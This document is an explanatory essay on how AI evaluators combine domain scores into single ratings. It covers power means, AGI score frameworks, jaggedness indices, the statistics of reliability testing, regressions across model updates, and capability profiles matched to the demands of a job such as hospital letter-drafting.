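*Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)*

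Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores and *p* is a number the assessor chooses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

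The choice of *p* determines how far a strength can offset a weakness, which is called compensation. The table applies four rules to a model that scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. The last column shows, for small changes, how many points the model must gain in one strong domain to offset each point lost in the weak one.

| Rule | *p* | Combined score | Points needed to offset one |
|---|---|---|---|
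| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | About 72 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50 | 81 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | No gain is enough |

People use both lenient and strict rules in everyday life. A decathlete can make up for a poor javelin throw with a fast 100 metres, but a learner driver who runs a red light fails the driving test however well they park.

When the ratings are success rates, each rule for combining them corresponds to a different way of working with the model. Suppose the ten domains are ten kinds of task, and the model succeeds 90% of the time at nine of them and 10% of the time at the tenth. Someone who gives it one task of each kind can expect it to succeed at 82% of them, the arithmetic mean of the ten rates.

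If the ten tasks are steps in one job and every step has to work, the model will finish about 4% of jobs. The geometric mean, 72%, suits this kind of job because a model with that success rate at every step would finish the same share. The harmonic mean, 50%, suits a user who repeats each task until it works. Completing all ten tasks will take 20 attempts on average, ten of them for the weak task, so half of the attempts succeed. Both calculations assume attempts are independent.

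The minimum suits a buyer who needs a guarantee, because the model has at least a 10% chance of success on whichever of the ten tasks comes up.

### A general intelligence score in ten parts

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models in ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, which a model earns by passing tasks adapted from tests for people. A total of 100 would mean AGI.

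| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old now, but their results still show how a total can hide uneven abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it had met the day before. The framework also lists tasks for people to mark but has no fixed set of questions, so two examiners could arrive at different totals.

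A system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, even though a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, the main weakness of their total score. They call the total a convenience and recommend reporting the ten scores alongside it. The total hides smaller gaps even more easily. Counting the people in a picture is one of the example tasks for visual perception, which is worth 4 points. A model that miscounted the people in every photograph but had no other fault would therefore still score at least 96%.

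### Stricter rules and different weights

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because real intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain. He recalculated the scores with several power means and averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. His total for GPT-5 is 58, one point above the total in the table.

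| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on the number Fourati substituted for zero scores. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31, and if he had kept the zero, it would have been 0. No test of GPT-5 could show which of these results is right, because they differ only in how zeros are treated.

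The stricter rules are also very sensitive to the lowest score. Fourati considers a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 61, while the geometric mean jumps from 16 to about 55 and the harmonic mean from 0 to about 50. Such a jump would be reasonable if memory had been holding back everything else, but GPT-5 was useful to many people without long-term memory, partly because it could take in long documents each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are inefficient and fail on tasks that last for weeks. They still compensate for the missing memory, and a score of zero doesn't reflect that.

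Fourati's combined measure gives GPT-5 24%, while the arithmetic mean gives it 58%. As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer to what versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test (10% and 18%). This is weak evidence because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made the questions. Scores on an easier version of ARC-AGI-2 might have matched the arithmetic mean.

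The result also depends on where an assessor applies the rule, because almost any system scores zero on something if its abilities are divided finely enough. Each of the ten domain scores is a weighted sum of scores for narrower abilities. When Fourati used a geometric mean inside the domains instead, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score fell from 60% to nearly zero because it couldn't do some minor tasks such as keeping a rhythm.

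Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that speed and memory shouldn't count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything can't build on experience. He suggests basing the weights mostly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and speed gets 6%.

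Those weights don't fix the problem he starts from. Reynolds splits one human ability into storage and retrieval, which leaves memory storage with 7% instead of its original 10%. With his weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to about 64, and a system that was perfect except for having no memory storage would get 93 instead of 90. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and wants laboratories to publish the equal-weight score too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evaluators should openly state their choice of weights for AI, because that choice, unlike the theory of human abilities, doesn't predate the dispute over AGI.

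### Testing whether a profile is stable

Reynolds also criticises one-off testing. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a new session. His profile stability index measures whether a model keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. Testers score all ten domains once, then repeat the tests after a delay, without the model's usual tools or with unfamiliar material. They calculate the correlation between the original profile and each new one, and then average the correlations to get *r*. (They first apply a standard transformation, because correlations don't average well directly.) The index is:

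*stability = (1 + r) / 2*

A value of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means it has reversed. A value of 0.5 means the new profile has no linear relation to the old one, so it does not indicate moderate stability.

Like any correlation, the index ignores the overall level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if removing a model's tools halved its score in every domain. A buyer would also need to see the scores. The index suits uneven systems better than even ones. If a model has exactly the same score in every domain, the correlation is undefined because the scores don't vary. If the scores are nearly equal, small random changes can make a reliable model look unstable.

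Reynolds proposes two more indices, one for whether a model retains what someone has taught it and one for whether it corrects its own mistakes. He keeps all three separate because each concerns a different kind of stability.

### Why users meet more errors than an average suggests

All these rules weight domains without asking how often a user needs them. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how much this can matter. He imagines a model's possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At certain points the model knows the right answer. In the gap between two such points it has to estimate from its neighbours, and its expected squared error is:

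*error = (distance to the point on the left × distance to the point on the right) / length of the gap*

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. Its average over the gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Suppose there are two gaps, one of length 9 and one of length 1. Their average length is 5. But if a user's tasks fall evenly along the line, nine out of ten will land in the long gap, so the average weighted by exposure is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Someone who could tolerate an average of 6 would adopt the model based on the first figure, then encounter gaps averaging 8.2. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who go to a bus stop at random times tend to arrive during the longer intervals between buses.

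If the known points are scattered at random along a long line, the gap a user lands in is on average exactly twice as long as the average gap. Adding more points at random shortens the gaps but leaves this ratio unchanged. In the small example, doubling the density would give gaps of 4.5 and 0.5, and the user would still land in the longer one 90% of the time. A model can therefore improve a great deal and remain just as uneven in relative terms. A developer who deliberately filled the longest gaps first would reduce this unevenness.

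Users also gain a lot if they can tell where the model is weak. Gans's formulas cover the case when a user who relies on the model for everything would only just break even. In that case, a user who could see the expected error in advance, and didn't use the model when that error was too high, would get about a third of the benefit of a perfect model.

Gans's result is theoretical, and he doesn't fit the model to data on real systems. Gans also assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line. In practice, many requests are for common tasks, and developers probably have the most training data for those, so requests may fall in the gaps less often than the model predicts. The inspection paradox also disappears if testers sample the user's own requests, because common requests then count for more. It is a problem mainly when assessors weight every category equally.

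A hospital example shows how large the effect can be in either direction. Suppose a model drafts 99% of letters correctly but gets only 30% of tablet counts right. The plain average is about 65%, which isn't enough to work out how often the model would be right in a particular department. On a ward where 95% of requests are for letters and the rest are for counts, it would get about 96% of requests right. In a pharmacy with the reverse mix, it would get about 33% right.

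### Why the profile can't be recovered

Weighting by use gives the ward an accurate forecast of its overall error rate, but the 96% average still doesn't show that the model gets most tablet counts wrong. A nurse who knew this could count tablets by hand and use the model for everything else. The average alone would lead her to trust the model equally for both.

No rule avoids this loss. If examiners gave whole points from 0 to 10 in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, there would be about 26 billion possible profiles but only 101 possible totals. Stricter rules group the profiles differently but still give many of them the same score. The Epoch index also reduces a model's many results to one number, although it does so by fitting a statistical model.

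Reporting an average together with a minimum shows that a weakness exists, but not which domain it is in. Every power mean treats the domains alike, so swapping two domains' scores doesn't change the result. Suppose one model scores 10 for writing and 90 in nine other domains, while another scores 10 for hearing and 90 in the other nine. They have the same arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the same minimum and the same spread. A hospital that needs a model to write discharge letters should reject the first and consider the second, but it can tell which is which only by comparing the separate scores with what the task requires.

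## How much testing a rating needs and how long it lasts

A hospital that wants separate scores for writing letters and counting tablets has to test the model on both. It also needs to know how many tests are enough and how long the results will stay valid, since developers now replace their models within months.

### What a clean test proves

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the hospital finds no errors in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so after *n* requests with no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 with that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 requests with no errors. If the model fails on one request, the hospital needs about 4,700 in total.

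The bound applies to the overall mix of requests in the sample, so a model can meet it and still fail at one type of task. If 1 request in 1,000 asks for a tablet count and the model gets every count wrong, 3,000 random trials have a 5% chance of including none of those requests. To get the same bound for each of 50 task types, the hospital has to run 3,000 trials on each type.

| What the hospital wants to show | Clean trials needed |
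|---|---|
| Under 0.1% failures across its usual mix of requests | 3,000 |
| Under 0.1% for each of 50 task types | 150,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold at once | About 345,000 |

Spreading 3,000 trials evenly over the 50 types of request gives each type 60, and 60 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for that type is below about 5%. If the hospital's requests are also spread evenly, 3,000 trials without a failure support 99.9% reliability overall but only 95% for any one type.

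The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 patient records 30 times each produces 3,000 results, but if the record alone determines whether the model fails, they count as only 100 trials and the bound rises to 3%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists other links between trials, such as shared users, shared source documents and earlier turns in the same conversation.

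Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. The worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to get through 520 prompts without a failure, so passing such a test does little to distinguish them.

### When fewer tests are enough

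The figure of 150,000 assumes that results on one task type don't help predict results on the others. Engineers can usually test less than this because their systems give similar results under similar conditions. According to the research and engineering office of the US Department of Defense, testers can cover a system with a very large number of possible states only if they can describe its performance well enough to estimate results between test points. The office adds that machine learning has no underlying theory that would make this easy. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

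Performance can be uneven even in simple arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In one template, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has. The fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model. Other fractions rarely caused failures, so a tester who tried only a slightly smaller and a slightly larger one would probably have missed the problem. The study used three small models, and larger ones may be less uneven.

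Tasks can also share structure. If all 50 types of request depend on copying a number from the record, and the model fails only at that step, then 3,000 trials spread over the 50 types test the step 3,000 times. Most real cases will need between 3,000 and 150,000 trials.

Statistical models can estimate how much the tasks have in common. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups tasks into domains and subdomains and combines the evidence across them. The US standards agency NIST analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that a related method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones.

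The savings depend on how accurate the assumed structure of skills is. Jo and Wilson fitted two models of underlying skills to the same test answers. One gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning because it attributed some wrong answers to a lack of world knowledge. An assessor could make a similar mistake by assuming that an AI system that counts pages correctly can also count tablets. People use the same skill for both, but a system with uneven capabilities might not.

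### Searching for failures

Testers can save effort by concentrating on places where a model seems likely to fail. For the mathematics templates, Kim and colleagues first tested random versions, noted which numbers appeared in the failures, and then tested those numbers more often. To estimate the overall failure rate, they weighted each result to correct for the uneven sampling. For the same precision, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing in the best case and just under four times fewer in another.

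The search has nothing to guide it until it finds a failure, and the team left out cases where failures were too rare to measure. The method is therefore better at measuring a known weak spot than at showing that none exists.

Adversarial testers try to make a model fail, and Kaur calculates how strongly a failed attempt suggests that the model is safe. Suppose an attack campaign works against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands it, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. In Kaur's example, an unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, so an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without any harm to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign works against 90% of both groups, withstanding it is no evidence that a model is safe. These rates are illustrative, and a real tester would have to find out how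 often an attack works against safe models, which attack success rates alone don't show.

Finding many failures doesn't show that a system is unreliable, either. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Raters therefore have to weight adversarial results by how often the same situations arise in the use being rated. Zhao adds that weighting can't make up for kinds of request that nobody tested.

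### Updates that break what used to work

TRL 9 requires proof from real use of a system in its final form, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may never reach a final form. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months of 2026. Each new version starts with no operational record of its own, and it could safely keep the previous version's rating only if it could still do everything that version did well.

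Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this on the narrow job of grading, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a search query. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model, and compared each model's grades with human ones.

When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a direct instruction, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a method that splits the judgement into several questions. With the direct instruction, 28.0% of all grades across two sets of queries went from right to wrong, which is nearly half of the grades the older model had got right.

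The newer model may have understood the passages almost as well as the older one. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that it ranked the passages in a similar order but used different cutoffs between grades. Anyone who relied on the exact grades would still have had to revise the instruction.

Smaller updates cause fewer new errors. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the direct instruction. That would still be far too many for a hospital that had shown its AI system's failure rate was below 0.1%, although such changes are probably rarer on tasks with clearer answers.

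In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found similar losses in small open-weight models with any reasoning mode switched off. They examined 43 to 125 programming tasks that each older version had solved, and every update broke 10 to 17 of them. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer. No single sign worked best for every task and update, so a tester can't rely on one to choose which old results to recheck.

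A service can also get worse while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the surrounding software. One change reduced the default amount of reasoning, which made answers much faster but slightly worse. Anthropic reversed it after users said they preferred quality.

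Another cause was a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, partly because it affected only those sessions. Anthropic had also added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

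### When a rating should expire

A rating should expire when the set-up it covers changes materially. Zhao's list of components for a language model includes its weights, standing instructions, document search, filters and request-routing software. A change in who uses the service or what they ask of it should also trigger a new assessment. GAO applies the same principle to reused hardware, but hardware changes much less often.

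Zhao would also reassess after a change to the marking scheme or the marker. If a hospital uses one model to mark letters written by another, an update to the marker can change the score even though the letters are no better or worse. Yu and colleagues' results show how large this effect could be, because their models were acting as markers. Zhao also recommends setting a review date in case nobody notices a change.

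Official guidance supports repeated testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing of AI systems to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after deployment. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system. They also keep their own set of test cases, separate from the developers', which should grow over time. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous testing and certification for particular tasks among its methods. But the 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so its rules don't apply to the chatbots the department's own staff use.

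A hospital couldn't repeat 150,000 trials after every update, but it could run the new version on cases the old one got right and count how many go wrong. By the same rule of three, if none of 3,000 randomly chosen cases goes wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the update broke fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the answers that were previously right. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and releases riskier changes gradually. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller assessments. A new version that passed testing in its final set-up could be at TRL 8, and would return to TRL 9 after working reliably on the wards.

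### Evidence from hundreds of millions of users

A developer could reply that a popular model gets more testing in a day than any laboratory could arrange. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate. At 100 million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a million would occur about 100 times a day, while 3,000 laboratory trials would have only a 0.3% chance of encountering it.

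Users also try wordings and tasks that no tester would think of, which is especially valuable when a model has uneven capabilities. Anthropic found the faults in Claude Code through user reports after its own tests had missed them.

Mass use is therefore good for finding faults but much less useful for showing that few remain. The rule of three requires someone to check the result of every trial, and most users don't report failures. If only one in 1,000 people who encountered the fault reported it, the developer would receive one report every ten days. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Other failures produce no complaints because nobody notices them.

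Users may also stop asking for things a model does badly. Suppose hospital staff ask for 100 tablet counts a week and the model gets 70 wrong. Staff warn each other, and soon they ask for only two. Errors fall from 70 a week to one or two, so the service looks much more reliable, although the model is no better at counting. A new pharmacist who hasn't heard the warning will still get wrong answers 70% of the time.

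The hospital can get better evidence from its own use by having experts check a random sample. If they find no errors in 3,000 letters from the wards, the hospital has its bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate for those letters and that version of the model. It would have to test tablet counts separately, because the staff have almost stopped asking for them.

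## Capability profiles as a replacement for a single level

A hospital that has tested a model separately on letters and tablet counts has the beginnings of a capability profile, a set of scores that are not combined into one. To use those scores to make a decision, the hospital can compare them with human performance or with the demands of the job. The demands of the job are closer to what the hospital wants to know about.

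### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris and colleagues compare models with people. Raw scores from different tests don't share a unit: AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, gives up to 15 points, while ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles, gives a percentage. Morris and colleagues therefore convert each score into the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average:

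*zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))*

Here *xᵢ* is the model's score on task *i*, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. The *max* and *min* clip extreme results. With *C* = 3, a model that is 12 standard deviations ahead of people gets a 3, so one superhuman result can't swamp all the others. The list of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index is their standard deviation across the *n* tasks:

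*J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (zₙ − z̄)²) / n)*

where *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two versions of Gemini.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
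| Average *z* | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

If people's scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 98% of the contestants in mathematics and worse than about 85% of people on the puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values, and it fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues chose these tests only to illustrate the method. Two tasks can't show that Gemini as a whole became more even, let alone that AI models in general are doing so.

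The index depends heavily on which tasks go into it. If testers added nine more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well on all of them, its index would drop from 1.50 to 0.86, although it would be just as bad at the puzzles. There is no obvious list of tasks to use. A list of ten or twenty human mental abilities is short enough to read, but nobody has shown that scores on them predict performance at work. Practical skills are easier for a buyer to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000.

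The index also depends on which people the system is compared with. The example compares Gemini with competition entrants in mathematics and with ordinary people on the puzzles. Suppose a sample of all adults averaged 1 point on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be about 12 standard deviations ahead, which clips to 3, and its index would rise to 2.01. If testers clipped at 2.3 instead, the 99th percentile, the index would be 1.66.

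Clipping can also hide progress. People averaged 93.1% on the test of everyday scenes. If their standard deviation were 5 points, GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% would be almost 8 standard deviations below average and would clip to −3. A successor that scored 78% would get −3 as well.

The index measures how even a model's abilities are, not how strong they are, so a low index doesn't mean a model is good. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has an index of 0, the same as one that matches people exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would fall to 0 if the model were as bad at mathematics as it was at the puzzles. Publishing the average *z* value beside the index would distinguish evenly good models from evenly bad ones, but a buyer would still need the profile to find out which task is the weak one.

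### Rating what a task requires

The human average is the wrong standard for many jobs. A pharmacy, for example, needs tablets counted more accurately than a typical adult would count them in a hurry. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates tasks and models on the same scales.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Length has its own scale because a question with ten easy sums gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a question with one, but requires no more skill at arithmetic.

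Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. As a rule of thumb, the team expected about one person in 10 to solve a task at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team hasn't yet checked these proportions with real people.

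The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level, because rating them by hand would have taken too long. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus on all 18 scales.

The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the team took the questions on which no other demand was higher and plotted the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

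Capability profiles help to explain contradictory results. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, respectively, while the hard OlymMATH problems require about 4 and sometimes 5.

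### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, the team trained a simple program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. The team compared this assessor with two others that used the question's text. One was a small language model trained to make the same prediction, and the other used a numerical summary of the question's words.

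Each figure in the table is the chance that an assessor predicts a higher probability of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The full comparison is in the earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), which averages the results over all 15 models and weights the more accurate ones more heavily.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summary |
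|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks the assessor had trained on | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings were no better than the trained language model at telling successes from failures on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar questions. Their probabilities were also more reliable. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

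The predictions were worst for the kind of model a buyer would choose today. When the benchmark was new, the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are that the benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain too few questions that the best models cannot answer. Harder questions may fix part of this. Until they are added, any ability above 5 is an extrapolation, and the 2026 models would probably exceed 5 on many of the scales.

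The team designed the levels so that a demand of 4 is twice a demand of 2, which would answer Kujawski's objection to doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't show whether the design succeeded, because the assessor is a random forest, a set of decision trees that only compare ratings with cutoffs. It would work equally well if the ratings only ranked the demands.

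Jagged models pose a more serious difficulty. The levels reflect how many people could do a task, so counting a few tablets would get a very low demand for quantitative reasoning. A model with an ability of 5 on that scale should almost never fail at it, and its profile would look reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's failures at counting objects in pictures would not appear in the profile, since the present scales cover only text. The method has better support in text, where the 15 models did fail more often as the demands rose. But the profile would still not predict a failure that depends on something no scale describes, such as the fraction 2/7 in the problem about the juggler.

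### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the method to workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They chose 18 basic abilities that employers can take for granted in adults but not in AI, such as working memory, planning and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark questions required. The team dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings of them didn't agree. It merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one ability often required others too.

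The team estimated these eight abilities for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to customer service, picked the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The points became weights in a suitability score:

*S = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + … + wₙθₙᵖ)^(1/p)*

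The *θ* values are the system's abilities, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The formula is a weighted power mean, so *p* sets how far a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. Prunty and colleagues used the geometric mean (*p* = 0).

All six systems had similar profiles. They were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in keeping track of objects and reasoning about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 work activities, mostly because they were better at planning and at combining information. The ranking hardly changed between activities because employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities each time. A single general ranking would have worked nearly as well for choosing among these six systems. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to third.

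Prunty and colleagues also varied *p*. Of the 15 pairs of systems, an average of almost 12 stayed in the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only once, for administrative work at the most lenient setting. But the scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. On the team's logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. The table shows how a system with those two values would score on a task that needed both abilities equally.

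| *p* | Kind of average | Suitability (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 4.90 |
| 0 | Geometric | 2.94 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.98 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.29 |

A company that approved every system scoring above 2 would accept this one under the first two rules and reject it under the others. The company can't use the data to determine which rule is right, because *p* represents its view of how the task works.

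The study doesn't show that the scores predict success at work. The team simulated 20 systems with known abilities and recovered those abilities fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the method, so it couldn't test whether real tasks follow them. The employees also rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the job requires. A receptionist may consider language the most important ability but need only an ordinary level of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot.

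They also concede that they tested base models in isolation, whereas companies usually deploy a model with tools, stored notes and other software. A program that keeps a list of where things are can make up for a model that loses track of objects. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) addresses this gap by measuring seven abilities outside any agent software and comparing them with how the model works as an agent.

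### Setting a minimum for each ability

Profiles are useful for justifying a decision to reject a system. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' earlier version, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average is well above the task's, but it will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands.

To approve a model, a buyer has to set the minimum ability above the demand, because a model whose ability equals the demand succeeds only half the time. The margin depends on how quickly the success rate rises with ability. Suppose the success rate follows the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch index, with a slope of 2 per level.

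| Ability above demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 levels | 50% |
| 1 level | 88% |
| 2 levels | 98% |
| 3.5 levels | 99.9% |

Now suppose the hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from typed records, including the number of tablets the patient has left. Prunty and colleagues say most organisations lack the collections of past tasks needed to rate demands directly, but a hospital has thousands of old records. Staff rate a few hundred of them. For each ability, they note the highest level that comes up regularly and add two levels. The ability levels of the two models are invented.

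| Ability | Demand | Minimum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the record | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Finding the relevant details | 3 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Medical knowledge | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Knowing what it doesn't know | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Model A has a higher average than Model B, 5.5 against 4.8, and a higher geometric mean, but only Model B meets every minimum. The hospital should therefore reject Model A for this job. When a record doesn't say how many tablets the patient received, Model A would miss the gap about 12% of the time and might put a made-up number in the letter.

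This rule is a capability floor that covers only the abilities the job needs. The hospital can also use it to see what it could change. If the software detected records with missing quantities and sent them to a pharmacist, the model would no longer have to detect them, and A would pass.

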